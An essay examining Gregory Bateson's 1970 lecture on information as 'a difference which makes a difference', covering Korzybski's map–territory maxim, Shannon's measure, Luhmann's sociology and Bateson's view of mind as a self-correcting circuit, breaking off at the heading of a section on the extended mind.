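# Gregory Bateson's "Form, Substance and Difference" (1970): information as a difference which makes a difference

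## The 1970 lecture and the map–territory question

*Form, Substance, and Difference* is a 1970 lecture by the anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1904–1980), who argued that only differences pass from the world into a mind. He used this claim to define information as a difference which makes a difference, and to describe mind as a whole circuit of causes that may extend beyond the body.

Bateson gave the lecture on 9 January 1970 at the Harvard Club in New York. It was the nineteenth in an annual series honouring Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who settled in the United States after the First World War and founded general semantics, a movement to reform the way people use language. The Institute of General Semantics printed the text that year in its *General Semantics Bulletin*, no. 37, and Bateson included it in his collected essays, *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972). In the introduction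 to that book, he wrote that he became "fully conscious" of what he had been doing only in late 1969, when he wrote this lecture.

Bateson's earlier work looked scattered. He had done fieldwork in New Guinea and Bali, much of it with Margaret Mead, then his wife. From 1949 to 1962 he held the title of "Ethnologist" at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, where he and a small team studied schizophrenia. Later he kept a dozen octopuses in his living room for over a year, ran a dolphin laboratory in the Virgin Islands, and in 1963 moved to the Oceanic Institute in Hawaii. Most of this work was connected by cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves. Bateson had encountered it in 1942, at a conference where the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the engineer Julian Bigelow were talking excitedly about feedback. After the war he joined the Macy Conferences on Cybernetics alongside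 the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann. He thought he had come close to the subject in his first book, *Naven* (1936), but had lacked the concept of negative feedback.

The standard example of negative feedback is the governor of a steam engine. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the spindle spins faster and the balls swing outward. The rising arms pull on a linkage that narrows the steam valve, so less steam reaches the cylinder and the engine slows. Then the balls sink, the valve opens and the engine speeds up again. The loop counteracts changes in speed because exactly one link reverses direction. Wider arms mean less steam, while the other links pass on an increase as an increase. If the linkage were connected so that wider arms opened the valve, the engine would speed up out of control. Elsewhere Bateson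 took up the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace's comparison of natural selection to this device.

The "form" and "substance" of the lecture's title stand for the two sides of an old dispute. Bateson said that Greek thinkers before Pythagoras asked what a thing is made of (earth, fire, water), while Pythagoras asked what its pattern is. He then moved quickly through the Gnostics, the alchemists and the French naturalist Lamarck, in an account that is probably best read as a list of his allies rather than as history. He claimed that the students of pattern had mostly been on the losing side, and that cybernetics and information theory had at last given them a formal basis.

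Bateson gave a better illustration in the introduction to *Steps*. He pointed out that the opening verses of Genesis deal briefly with the origin of matter, then describe at length how God divided light from darkness and land from water. He thought modern science had kept the same split, with conservation laws for matter and energy on one side and laws of order and information on the other. Order, he went on, comes from sorting, and the "difference" of the title comes in here because in sorting one difference causes another. Someone who sorts black balls from white ones turns a difference in colour into a later difference in place.

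### Korzybski's maxim

Korzybski's maxim that the map is not the territory comes from his book *Science and Sanity* (1933). *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* (2026), an essay on the history of the metaphor from the blog Mapping as Process, transcribes the less well-known passage around the maxim. In that passage, Korzybski imagines a map that places three cities in the order Dresden, Paris, Warsaw, when their actual order from west to east is Paris, Dresden, Warsaw. The map shows all three cities, but it is wrong because it puts Paris in the middle. A traveller who trusted it would waste effort, and in an emergency, such as an urgent call for a doctor, the mistake could do harm.

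Korzybski qualified his maxim that a map is not the territory. A correct map has a structure similar to the territory's, and this "accounts for its usefulness". By structure he meant relations, such as one city lying between two others. He added an idea from the American philosopher Josiah Royce that an ideally correct map would include a map of itself, which would include a map of that map, and so on without end.

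According to Mapping as Process, Korzybski's popularizer S. I. Hayakawa in 1939 kept the statement that the map is not the territory but dropped the condition that a correct map has a similar structure to the territory, and most later writers followed him. Bateson also quoted only the first part, as the point on which his audience already agreed. But the question he then asked them, "What is it in the territory that gets onto the map?", concerns the omitted part about structure.

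### Why only difference gets across

Bateson said that maps record differences, whether in altitude, vegetation, population or anything else. If the territory were uniform, a surveyor could draw only its boundary, which is where the territory stops being like its surroundings. Even the height of a single hill is a difference, since a hill marked 412 metres is 412 metres above sea level.

He then asked where a difference is located. The paper he was reading from differed from the wood of the lectern in colour, texture and shape. He said this difference was obviously not in the paper or the wood, nor in the space or time between them. (He called a difference across time "change".) He concluded that a difference is "an abstract matter". He gave no reasons for ruling out these locations, but a simple one is that if the lectern were taken away, the paper would be unchanged, yet there would no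 longer be a difference between the two.

Bateson's elimination shows that a difference has no location, but the same is true of every relation. Mont Blanc is taller than Ben Nevis, and that relation isn't located anywhere, yet it held before anyone measured either mountain. So a difference can lack a location without depending on an observer. Bateson sometimes wrote as if he had also shown that differences depend on an observer, and most of the difficulty in the lecture comes from this.

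Bateson then asked what the map itself represents. Someone went out with a retina or a measuring stick and then drew on paper a representation of what was already a representation on the retina. Behind that lies another, in what Bateson called an infinite regress, and he concluded, "The territory never gets in at all." For him, the territory is what Immanuel Kant called the *Ding an sich*, the thing in itself, and the mental world consists only of "maps of maps of maps". Bateson made a milder version of the point about scientific data in *Steps*. Nobody records a weight as such, only a comparison with another weight or the reading on a meter, and a voice on tape is a pattern of magnetization.

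Bateson's series of maps differs from Royce's regress, although the wording is similar. Royce's maps nest inside one another without end, because each has to contain a picture of itself. Bateson's run back in a line from the paper towards the hillside, and nothing in his description makes that line endless. It goes from the ink to the surveyor's notes, then to nerve signals, the retina, light and finally the hill. Bateson can fairly claim that each stage receives only a transform, his word for the new form a difference takes at each step of its path. No part of the hillside gets into the surveyor's head. That is enough to support Korzybski's maxim, but it leaves open whether the hill had differences of its own to pass on.

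### Pleroma and creatura

Bateson named the two sides of this divide with Gnostic words from Carl Jung's *Seven Sermons to the Dead*, which Jung wrote in 1916 under the name of Basilides, a second-century Gnostic. The pleroma is the world in which forces and impacts cause events, as when one billiard ball hits another and moves it, and it contains no distinctions or, as Bateson preferred to put it, no differences. In the creatura, differences bring about effects. For example, a driver stops because a traffic light is red rather than green, and the light does not supply the energy for the stop.

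Bateson introduced the pleroma and the creatura as "two worlds of explanation", which suggests two ways of describing the same things. His treatment of a heat engine fits that reading. In the engine, a cylinder of gas touches a hot source and a cold source alternately, so the gas expands and contracts, driving a piston. A physicist describing the pleroma calculates how much energy the temperature difference makes available. A student of the creatura sees the same cylinder as a sense organ triggered by a temperature difference.

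Bateson did not hold to this. Hoffmeyer (2008), in *A Legacy for Living Systems*, a collection of essays on Bateson, cites later definitions from a book that Bateson's daughter Mary Catherine completed after his death and published in 1987. In these definitions, the pleroma is nonliving matter, the world that physics and chemistry describe. The creatura is still a world of explanation, in which the phenomena are themselves governed by difference and information. A stone could fall under either description in the 1970 wording, depending on the purpose, but it always belongs to the pleroma under the later definitions.

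### Are there differences in the territory?

Two statements in the lecture are hard to reconcile. Bateson said that the pleroma "knows nothing of difference and distinction", and that we have attributed to it whatever distinctions we find there. A little later he spoke of the process by which "differences immanent in the territory become differences immanent in the map", where "immanent" means present within. If the territory is the thing in itself, as he had said, and so part of the pleroma, the two statements imply that it both has differences and has none.

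Bateson's own example of a heat engine adds to this problem. Each cycle reduces the temperature difference between the hot source and the cold source, and the engine stops when the difference reaches zero. This would happen even with nobody there to observe it, so the temperature difference helps explain the engine's behavior in the physicist's description too.

Tyrone Cashman, in a chapter of Hoffmeyer's collection, thinks Bateson contradicted himself outright. In his reconstruction of the argument, what gets from territory to map is difference. Differences are abstract, so they do not exist in space and time, but everything in the territory does. The territory therefore has no differences that could get onto the map. The reconstruction is valid, but the premise that everything in the territory exists in space and time is Cashman's, not Bateson's. It is open to doubt because, as in the Mont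 Blanc example, relations hold between things in space without being located in space themselves. Without that premise, Bateson could have said consistently that differences are abstract and that the territory is full of them, had he not also said that the pleroma has none.

A footnote to the lecture gives Bateson a way to resolve this problem. He wrote there that the map–territory relation holds at every step of a difference's path. Whatever carries the difference before a step is the territory, and whatever carries it after the step is the map. The same thing can therefore be both, as one woman can be both a daughter and a mother. The pattern of light on the surveyor's retina is a map of the hillside and the territory for the optic nerve. On this reading, the differences immanent in the territory are the differences at the previous stage of the path, and Bateson can talk about them without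 making any claim about the thing in itself.

That clears up the wording for every link but the first. Bateson said that difference travels from the wood and the paper into his retina. The light coming off the paper differs from the light coming off the wood because the two surfaces absorb light differently, and this difference is not a map of anything. Either the chain begins with a difference that is not itself a map, or there is no account of why the light differed. Korzybski's condition raises the same problem. The map with Paris in the middle is wrong because the cities lie in another order. If people have only maps of maps, it is hard to say what makes that map wrong, except that it conflicts with other maps.

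Bateson returned to the problem in *Mind and Nature* (1979), in a passage that Cashman quotes. He wrote that distinctions that remain undrawn "are not". In a footnote he allowed that there are "latent differences", which for whatever reason do not make a difference, and said that these are not information. Cashman reads this as making a concession and then withdrawing it. A kinder reading is possible. A distinction is something a person or an animal draws, so it is fairly trivial that an undrawn one does not exist, whereas a difference can exist without being drawn. But Bateson immediately went on to quote William Blake's remark that the existence of the "corporeal" is an imposture, which gives the kinder reading little support.

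Cashman proposes a two-part repair. He first argues that the senses receive change, which happens at a place and a time, rather than difference, which does not. He made this point to Bateson after a 1974 talk in which Bateson had shown that a finger pressed straight down on a small mound of chalk feels nothing, while a finger drawn across it feels the mound distinctly. Bateson answered that change is difference plus a clock. His answer seems the stronger one, because the moving finger meets a change only if the board with chalk on it differs from the board without it.

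The second part is stronger. Cashman argues that perception is always indirect but action is not: "I can never feel the pencil directly, but I can break it directly." People change the world with their hands, watch how their maps change in response, and discard the maps that fail. The sight of a broken pencil is itself another map, but the person holding the pencil cannot choose what it shows. Similarly, a traveller who follows Korzybski's bad map discovers the error by arriving in the wrong city.

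Cashman ends by accepting latent differences in the pleroma, and Bateson could accept them too with a small change to his argument. He would have to replace his statement that the pleroma contains no differences with the claim that none of its differences is information until something responds to it.

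## Information as a difference which makes a difference

Bateson used a piece of chalk to arrive at his definition of information as "a difference which makes a difference". The chalk differs from everything else in the universe, and the location of each of its molecules differs from all the locations where it might have been. These differences are endless, but an eye or a fingertip responds to only a few of them, and only those few become information.

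The word "difference" has two meanings in the phrase "a difference which makes a difference." The first is an unlikeness between things, such as the chalk and the blackboard. The second is an effect, a change in the receiver that would not have happened without the unlikeness. The chalk's distance from the moon is also a difference, but it has no effect on a teacher writing at the board, so it is not information for her.

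Bateson also explained, in a clause that shorter quotations leave out, that a difference can have an effect because the nerve pathways have their own supply of energy and "are ready to be triggered". Light travels from the chalk to the eye on energy supplied from behind, as a hammer blow travels down a nail. Past the retina, each nerve cell uses its own metabolic energy to recreate the difference and pass it on. For this reason he disliked the term "nerve impulse" and preferred "news of a difference". He acknowledged exceptions both outside and inside the body. Relays in a telegraph line add energy at each stage, and muscles pull on one another mechanically.

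A signal may also have an effect only when another signal accompanies it. Bateson described two neurons, A and B, that can make a third neuron, C, fire only when they fire together. Neurophysiologists call this summation, but he thought the word misleading, because C responds to the difference between A firing with B and A firing alone. A's firing therefore makes a difference only when B fires too.

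Bateson presented all this as a modification of Immanuel Kant, who, "if I understand him correctly", had asserted in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that the most elementary aesthetic act is the selection of a fact. This is probably a misreading, though Bateson's definition doesn't need Kant's support. The aesthetic judgements in Kant's book are mainly judgements of taste, such as that a rose is beautiful, and Kant separates them at the outset from judgements that give knowledge of an object. The two men also had different reasons for thinking that the chalk itself never enters the mind. Bateson thought there were too many facts about it for the senses to take in. Kant thought the senses present things only as they appear in space and time, so the chalk in itself would stay out of reach even if there were just one fact about it.

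### Letters, tax forms and heat engines

Bateson argued that something that does not exist can be a cause in the world of communication, because zero is different from one. "The letter which you do not write can get an angry reply", and an income tax form that nobody fills in can prompt the tax office to act. The energy for that action comes from the food the officials eat, not from the missing form.

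Bateson's examples of the unwritten letter and the unfiled tax form depend on a condition he left unstated. A missing letter has an effect only if someone was expecting it, and most of the letters people don't write are expected by nobody. A missing form has an effect only if the tax office compares the forms it receives with a list of people who owe one. It would be just as accurate to say that this comparison, which is a real event, causes the demand for payment. This makes it less mysterious that something absent can be a cause, but Bateson's main point still holds. The difference between two taxpayers, that one sent in the form and the other did not, explains why only one of them got a demand. The clerks, the energy they work with and the list are the same for both, so they cannot explain it.

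The receiver can be an egg or a plant as well as a person. In an essay on symmetry in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson pointed out that an unfertilized frog's egg is the same all the way round its equator. The point where the sperm enters marks one meridian as different from the rest, and that meridian becomes the plane between the embryo's left and right halves. A prick from a fine fibre has the same effect, so the egg's energy for growth can't come from whatever pricks it. Similarly, flowers such as the sweet pea derive from a form with five equal axes, and the angle at which the flower's branch leaves the main stem singles out one of them. Very occasionally, such a plant produces a flower at the tip of the main stem, where there is no such angle, and that flower is radially symmetrical, like a cup.

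The heat engine fits the definition much less well. A temperature difference moves the piston, so it makes a difference, but it also provides the energy, and the piston has no other source. An ideal engine running between 400 and 300 kelvins can convert at most a quarter of the heat it absorbs into work (1 − 300/400), and this fraction shrinks as the two temperatures approach each other. A room thermostat would have been a clearer example, because a temperature difference trips its switch while the boiler burns its own fuel.

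Bateson acknowledged that the engine was unusual, because the difference that drives it is one of energy. In *Steps* he described it as a case where information overlaps with negative entropy, a physicist's term for order or available energy. But he can't both count the engine's temperature difference as information and define information as requiring energy from the receiver.

### Shannon's bits and Wiener's organization

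Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, had published a very different treatment of information in 1948. He wanted to know how much a channel such as a telephone line could carry, so he set meaning aside. In his theory, an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a rare outcome carries more than a common one. The average over all outcomes measures how uncertain the result is beforehand. *Toward a Calculus of Redundancy* (Leydesdorff, Johnson and Ivanova, 2017) gives this average as H = −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ).

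Suppose one person in eight fails to file a tax form. A missing form then carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a filed one carries log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. The average is (1/8 × 3) + (7/8 × 0.19), or about 0.54 bits per taxpayer. These figures are the same whether or not the tax office reacts to the difference between a missing form and a filed one. If it doesn't react, it receives no information in Bateson's sense. If it does, it receives some, but his definition gives no way to say how much.

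Bateson treated the two ideas as one in a 1971 essay on alcoholism, where he defined a "bit" of information as a difference which makes a difference. In the same essay he wrote that a resting nerve fibre has the same informational relevance as an active one, because each state differs from the other by the same amount. He was right that the absence of a signal can carry information. On Shannon's measure, however, a signal and its absence carry equal amounts only when they are equally probable. In the tax example, the missing form carries more than fifteen times as much information as the filed one.

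Shannon's theory includes a quantity closer to what Bateson needed, mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the tax office sends a demand to every non-filer and to nobody else, the forms and the demands share the full 0.54 bits. If it sends demands to only a random half of the non-filers, the shared information falls to about 0.21 bits, and if it ignores the forms, to zero. Mutual information still differs from Bateson's information, because two things can be correlated without either affecting the other.

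Norbert Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name, thought of information as order. *Norbert and Gregory* (Ramage, 2009), which compares Wiener and Bateson, quotes Wiener's definition of information as "a measure of [the] degree of organization" of a system. Wiener treated information as the negative of entropy, so it rises as disorder falls, whereas Shannon's H rises with uncertainty. Papers filed alphabetically are better organized than the same papers in a heap, even when nobody is using them. In Bateson's sense, that order becomes information when it changes a clerk's search.

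Ramage calls Bateson's cybernetics "soft" and describes information in it as a process of human meaning formation. This fairly describes how therapists and sociologists have used the idea, but it is too narrow for the definition itself, which also covers a frog's egg responding to a difference without finding meaning in it.

Bateson used Wiener's term "negative entropy" loosely when he applied it to every difference that activates a sense organ. Entropy in physics is measured in joules per kelvin, but as Leydesdorff and colleagues note, Shannon's entropy has no units. No one could calculate the thermodynamic entropy of an unwritten letter, one of Bateson's examples of a difference that can have effects.

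### Where the phrase came from

Bateson had much of the idea by 1951. Schroeder (2017), in *The Difference that Makes a Difference for the Conceptualization of Information*, quotes a chapter from that year in which Bateson wrote that "difference is a relationship" and that every piece of information asserts one thing and denies its opposite. The full phrase appears in the 1970 lecture. In his essay on symmetry, written for a genetics journal, Bateson added that the difference is made "in some later event". Schroeder thinks Bateson later dropped these words because he liked the ambiguity of the shorter form, but this is doubtful because the lecture as printed in 1970 already lacks them. Bateson may have worded the idea more carefully for the geneticists.

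Bateson's main rival for priority is Donald MacKay, a British physicist whom Anta (2023), in *Information, meaning and physics*, places in an "English School" of information theory active between 1946 and 1956. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2017), in *A Difference That Makes a Difference*, credits the phrase to both men. Leydesdorff (2016), in *Information, Meaning, and Intellectual Organization in Networks of Inter-Human Communication*, says that MacKay defined information in 1969 as "a distinction which makes a difference" and that Bateson followed him, but gives no page for the quotation. Schroeder quotes a question from MacKay's 1969 book, "To what does information make a difference?", which MacKay offered as a route to a definition. The two men could have exchanged ideas much earlier, because MacKay spoke in 1951 at one of the Macy Conferences, the series to which Bateson belonged.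 On this evidence, MacKay has a good claim to the idea, but Bateson keeps his claim to the exact wording he used.

Parts of the phrase predate Bateson's paper. William James argued in *Pragmatism* (1907) that there can be no difference anywhere that fails to make a difference elsewhere. He meant this as a test for idle disputes. If it would make no difference which side was right, the two sides do not really disagree. Bateson used similar words for nearly the opposite view, since in his example a piece of chalk is full of real differences that have no effect. The page *Gregory Bateson* on the website Information Philosopher suggests that the philosopher Herbert Feigl may have originated the phrase in 1949, but offers no evidence.

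Schroeder also finds a forerunner in John Wilkins, a seventeenth-century writer on secret codes. Wilkins observed that any difference the senses can detect can express thoughts, and that two distinguishable signs are enough if the users accept some extra labour. His observation anticipates binary code more than it does Bateson, because it concerns what a sender can use and holds even if nobody responds.

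### Objections to the definition

Schroeder complains that "makes a difference" is an idiom that can mean either having an effect or being important, and readers can choose whichever meaning suits them. He therefore drops that half of the phrase and gives a mathematical account of "difference" alone. He models it on orthogonality, the relation between two lines at right angles. The relation must be symmetrical, so if x differs from y, then y differs from x. Anything that differs from itself must also differ from everything. This second rule accommodates the zero vector, which counts as perpendicular to every vector, including itself. Ordinary unlikeness obeys it trivially, since nothing is unlike itself. Schroeder reports that structures built this way are a special case of those produced by his own definition of information, which is based on the ways many things can become one.

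The mathematics may be useful, but it no longer describes Bateson's information. It includes no receiver, no response and no before and after, so a filed tax form and a missing one would differ in Schroeder's sense whatever the tax office did. A simpler repair is to restore the words "in some later event". "Makes a difference" then means "has an effect", whether or not the effect is important.

If effects are what matter, though, the definition seems to cover every cause. A billiard ball arriving from the left sends the next ball in a different direction than one arriving from the right. Dennett comes close to accepting this result. He allows that a butterfly's wingbeat may lead to a hurricane, and is willing to call any difference with further effects information. He excludes inert historical facts, such as whether some of the gold in his teeth once belonged to Julius Caesar. That question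 has a true answer, but probably nothing in the world today depends on it.

Bateson wanted to exclude billiard balls, and the clause about energy would do so, because the struck ball moves on energy from the ball that hits it. But he would then have to give up the heat engine as an example, and the clause would still include too much. A mousetrap and a slope of loose snow each store their own energy until something triggers its release, yet few people would say that the snow receives information from a skier. Bateson's remaining defence is to require that the response be part of a closed circuit of causes, and a single avalanche is not part of one.

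According to the abstract of the paper *Information*, information in everyday use can mislead but can never be false, and deliberately misleading data is misinformation. Bateson's definition also covers falsehoods. A forged tax form that earns its sender a refund makes a difference to the tax office, so it counts as information just as an honest one does. A writer in the trade magazine *Quality Digest* treats this as an advantage because, in the writer's view, Bateson moved the concept of information away from correctness and toward consequence.

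Bateson's definition seems right for explaining behaviour, since people act on false reports and true ones in the same way. It is less helpful for explaining how anyone finds out that a report was false. His idea of transforms provides part of that explanation. An honest tax form is a transform of the taxpayer's income, while a forged one is a transform of the forger's plans, which the clerk mistakes for a transform of a taxpayer's income. But to describe the mistake this way, Bateson has to consider where the difference came from as well as what it did.

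Loet Leydesdorff, a communication scholar in Amsterdam, has for years raised another objection. He and his coauthors wrote in *Toward a Calculus of Redundancy* that a difference may matter to one system and not to another, so information in Bateson's sense exists only relative to a receiving system. The missing tax form, for example, matters to the tax office but not to the postman. Bateson could easily accept this, since he had said of the nerve pathways that "the question is already implicit in them". His definition would only need to say that a difference is information for a given receiver if what the receiver later does depends on it.

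In *meaning of meaning*, a message to a mailing list, Leydesdorff (2004) also objects that Bateson did not separate information from meaningful information. He prefers to keep the word "information" for Shannon's uncertainty, which he regards as purely mathematical because it comes before any reference to a system. What Bateson called information is then a selection from that uncertainty. But Shannon's measure isn't entirely independent of a receiver. Before anyone can calculate 0.54 bits, someone has to decide that the outcomes are "filed" and "not filed", and that the colour of the ink doesn't count. That decision is already a selection from endless differences, like the one Bateson described with the chalk.

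### From nerve pathways to social systems

In 1984 the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann applied Bateson's definition of information to the study of society. In his theory, a society consists of communications, while people and their thoughts belong to its environment. A legal system, for instance, would consist of pleas, rulings and statutes that refer to one another. Luhmann combined this view with autopoiesis, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's idea that a living system continually produces its own components.

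In Bateson's lecture, the receiver was usually a nerve or a person with energy to respond. In Luhmann's theory, it is a network of communications, which responds with more communication. Luhmann so defined information as an event that selects which state the system is in. Ramage quotes a 1991 lecture in which Luhmann said that a difference is information only if it "instigates a change of state in the system". A legible second copy of a summons that a court has already dealt with would therefore give the court no information.

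The distinctions a system already uses determine which events can change its state. Leydesdorff (2009), in *Luhmann Reconsidered*, gives the example of a murder trial, where what the accused intended can separate first-degree from second-degree murder only because the law has those two categories. Luhmann's step is fairly natural, since Bateson had also held that the receiver already has a question when the answer arrives.

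Leydesdorff admires much of the theory but thinks Luhmann made it untestable. Luhmann set aside the raw variation reaching a system as noise, and wrote only about the variation that the system selects and the meanings it uses to select it. This leaves researchers with no record of what the system passed over, so they cannot test a proposed rule of selection. Leydesdorff begins his paper with Karl Popper's story about the psychoanalyst Alfred Adler, who explained the case of a child he had never seen and cited his "thousandfold experience" as justification. Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as further experience.

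Leydesdorff would keep the idea that social systems select by their own codes, but treat it as a hypothesis and measure what happens. For example, a researcher could list the facts put before a court and count how many altered a verdict. In his 2016 chapter, Leydesdorff proposed a measure of this general kind, based on mutual information among three variables, and used 164 documents by the information scientist Blaise Cronin as a sample. His criticism seems right, and it weakens Bateson's account less than Luhmann's. Bateson's account still includes the chalk's unselected differences, so an investigator can ask why the eye responded to some differences and not others.

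Bateson's influence on family therapy was more practical. His former collaborators founded the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto on his work, and a school in Milan under Mara Selvini Palazzoli also drew on it. Both treated a patient's trouble as a problem of the whole family, in which what one person says or leaves unsaid changes what the others do. Ramage links this to Bateson's view of information, but the definition probably had little influence on how these therapies began, because the Palo Alto group published a major book in 1967, three years before the lecture, and was building on his earlier work on conflicting messages in families.

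In *The Fundamental Problem of the Science of Information*, Cárdenas-García and Ireland (2019) want to base a single theory of information on Bateson's definition. They start from biosemiotics, the study of how living things produce and interpret signs. They list other kinds of information, including Shannon's, the hereditary information in the genome and what people learn, and propose that Bateson's is the broadest. They argue that the definition has an objective side, because a difference is an elementary unit, and a subjective side, because a difference's effect depends on an organism living in an environment. Their central problem is how a human being that begins as a single cell, with almost no knowledge of its surroundings, comes to recognize them and see itself as part of them.

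This suits the growing organism, which has to respond to differences before it can know anything, but it is less convincing as a basis for all the other kinds of information. Cárdenas-García and Ireland's own test is that the most inclusive definition should explain what the others explain, and the tax form is a difficulty for them. The 3 bits in a missing form follow from how often people fail to file, and can't be derived from how the tax office responds.

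## Mind as a circuit and where its boundary falls

For Bateson, the simplest unit of mind is a circuit that carries transforms of difference and can correct itself by trial and error. A man felling a tree forms such a circuit only together with the axe and the tree. An avalanche does not form one, because its effects do not feed back to guide the next avalanche.

### The axe and the tree

Suppose the man's last stroke landed too high. The cut face of the trunk now has a ragged upper edge, which reflects light differently from the wood below. This difference in light causes a difference between neighbouring parts of his retina, then a difference in his brain, then a difference in the signals his nerves carry to his arms. His muscles contract a little differently, the axe flies lower, and the cut changes shape. The next stroke starts from the new cut, so the explanation has to go "round and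 round that circuit", as Bateson put it.

In his 1971 essay on alcoholism, Bateson argued that no part of such a system can control the rest on its own. The man aims the axe according to the shape of the cut already in the tree. Bateson therefore objected to the ordinary sentence "I cut down the tree", which implies that the mind is entirely inside the man.

Bateson was right that the correction depends on the whole loop, but the parts play very different roles in it. Only the man has a goal, which is to fell the tree. Bateson could answer that a governor also has a goal, the speed an engineer set, and that the man's purpose likewise comes from a wider circuit, such as an employer who needs timber. That explains how the man came to have the purpose, but it is still his, and not the tree's, while he swings the axe.

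### The blind man's stick

Bateson imagined a blind man tapping his way along a street with a stick. He asked whether the man's mental system ends at his skin, at the handle of the stick, halfway down it or at the tip, and called these "nonsense questions". The stick transmits differences. A kerb stops the tip sooner than flat pavement would, the stick passes the jolt to the man's hand, and he lifts his foot. His step closes the loop by changing which part of the street the stick touches next, although it doesn't alter the street itself as an axe alters a tree.

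Bateson's rule was to draw the system's boundary so that it doesn't cut any pathway needed for the explanation. If the question is why a blind man walking with a stick lifted his foot, the system has to include the stick and the street, because a boundary at his hand would leave the jolt he felt there unexplained. When he sits down to lunch, the stick has no effect on how he eats, so a system meant to explain his eating doesn't include it.

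Bateson said that the limits of an individual mind depend on what "we wish to understand or explain", which invites the objection that such a boundary looks more like the boundary of an explanation than of a mind. Two people watching the same man at the same moment, one curious about his walking and the other about his breathing, would draw the boundary of his mind in different places.

The rule is not arbitrary, though it gives no single answer to where a person's mind ends. An observer chooses what to explain, here the man's walking, but whether the stick carries differences that guide his walking is a fact about the man and the stick. Similarly, a geographer picks a point on a river, and the hills then determine the boundary of the area that drains to it. Bateson seems to have accepted that there is no single answer. In *Mind and Nature* (1979), he wrote that the boundaries of the individual,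 if they are real at all, are not spatial, and compared them to the outlines that mathematicians draw round the members of a set.

### Memory in a loop

Bateson counted relevant stored records as part of a mind, but he thought that even the simplest circuit has a kind of memory without storage. A governor's action at Time 2 depends partly on its action at Time 1, and the interval between them is the time information takes to travel round the loop. For example, after a governor admits more steam on a hill, it responds to a speed that it helped to produce.

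A delay in the circuit can cause trouble. Bateson tells how engineers who could not predict whether a new engine would run steadily consulted the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who found that they had left time out of their calculations. The size of a correction depends on the error at one moment, but the correction arrives later, when the error has changed.

A correction can make an error worse, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an engine is running 10 revolutions a minute too slow, and each trip round the loop corrects its speed by g times the error at the start of the trip. The new error is then (1 − g) times the old one. If g is 0.5, the engine is 10 too slow, then 5, then 2.5, and it settles at the right speed. If g is 2.5, it is 10 too slow, then 15 too fast, then 22.5 too slow, and the swings grow until something breaks.

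The loop has memory only in a thin sense. The engine's present speed depends partly on the governor's last action, but nothing in the loop keeps a record of a hill the engine climbed last week. A falling stone's position also depends on where it was a moment ago. The loop adds only that the effects of a part's earlier action return to that part. This feedback is enough to correct an axe stroke, but remembering a telephone number also requires stored records.

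### Does a governor have a mind?

By the lecture's definition, an engine with a governor is a minimal mind. Bateson largely accepted this result, adding that more complicated systems were "perhaps more worthy" of being called mental. Many readers will conclude from it that the definition is too loose.

In *Mind and Nature*, Bateson set out six conditions that a mind must meet. It must consist of interacting parts, and differences must trigger their interaction. Its processes need energy supplied by the receiver, and circular or more complex chains of causes. The effects of a difference must be transforms of it. These transforms must form a hierarchy of logical types, Bertrand Russell's term for levels such as things and classes of things. For example, a message about how to read other messages is on a higher level than those messages.

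The hierarchy condition is the most likely to exclude a governor. A simple governor responds when the engine runs too fast. Responding when the correction itself is too slow requires further loops, and Bateson thought that adding such loops led quickly to autonomy. He wrote only that whether the simple machine controls itself "may be disputed". But he also found a hierarchy in any circuit, because whether the whole engine holds a steady speed is a question on a different level from how one part moves the next. So the stricter list does not clearly exclude the governor.

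The list excludes single particles. Bateson rejected the idea, which he found in Samuel Butler and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, that the smallest pieces of matter have some mental striving. He thought mental process needs differentiated parts, so something without parts can't have it.

In a 1969 talk reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson said that "the man plus the computer plus the environment" thinks, rather than the computer alone, because the whole system engages in trial and error. He allowed that a computer that controls its own temperature does some simple thinking within itself.

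### A larger Mind and a smaller self

Circuits can be parts of larger circuits. The man with the axe is part of a household that needs firewood, and the household is part of a larger circuit that includes the forest, which may or may not regrow. Bateson concluded that each individual mind is a subsystem of a larger Mind, which is immanent in society and the planet's ecology. He called this larger Mind "comparable to God" and thought it was perhaps what some people mean by the word, though it exists within the world. In the 1969 talk he said that immanent mind, unlike the Supreme Mind of Aristotle and Aquinas, can go insane.

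The evidence for mind is weaker in larger systems such as forests, and weaker still for the whole planet. In *Mind and Nature*, Bateson wrote that a redwood forest is undoubtedly self-corrective, because a species whose numbers jump one year usually returns to its ordinary level within a few years. But he found it hard to say which part of a forest acts as its sense organ, and he knew of no study that treated its supplies of food, water and light as carrying information. So a forest meets the condition about circular causes more clearly than the one about differences.

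Bateson said that Freud had enlarged the mind inward, to include unconscious processes, and that he himself was enlarging it outward. Both changes make the conscious self a smaller part of the mind, and he thought some humility was appropriate. His essay on alcoholism gives a practical case. The sober drinker tries to control his drinking by willpower, as if the conscious self were in charge of the rest of him. Alcoholics Anonymous asks him to first admit that he is powerless over alcohol, and Bateson regarded this as a more accurate account of how the person works.

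Bateson also drew a political conclusion, arguing that people who think of mind as theirs alone will see the world around them as mindless, and so as something to exploit. He said that perhaps the most important task was to learn to think in the new way, but admitted, "I don't know how to think that way." He could explain the idea, but if he were cutting down a tree, he would still think that Gregory Bateson was cutting it down. Even so, he told his audience to "trust no policy decisions" from anyone who did not yet have the habit of thinking like this.

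By Bateson's own standard, then, no one should trust his policy decisions either. He set the standard so high because of Adelbert Ames's experiments on depth perception. In one of them, which Bateson described in the 1969 talk, a viewer looks through a hole in a plank at a packet of cigarettes three feet away and a book of matches six feet away. Sliding the plank works a hidden lever that reverses how the two objects shift against each other. The matches now look half their size and three feet away, and the cigarettes look twice their size and six feet away. Knowing about the lever does not let the viewer control what he sees.

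The experiment supports Bateson's distinction between knowing something and having the habit of seeing it, but it gives less support to his advice about policy. A viewer who still sees the matches in the wrong place can measure the distance with a tape. Similarly, an official who thinks of a lake as separate from herself can still find out what sewage does to it.

### The extended mind

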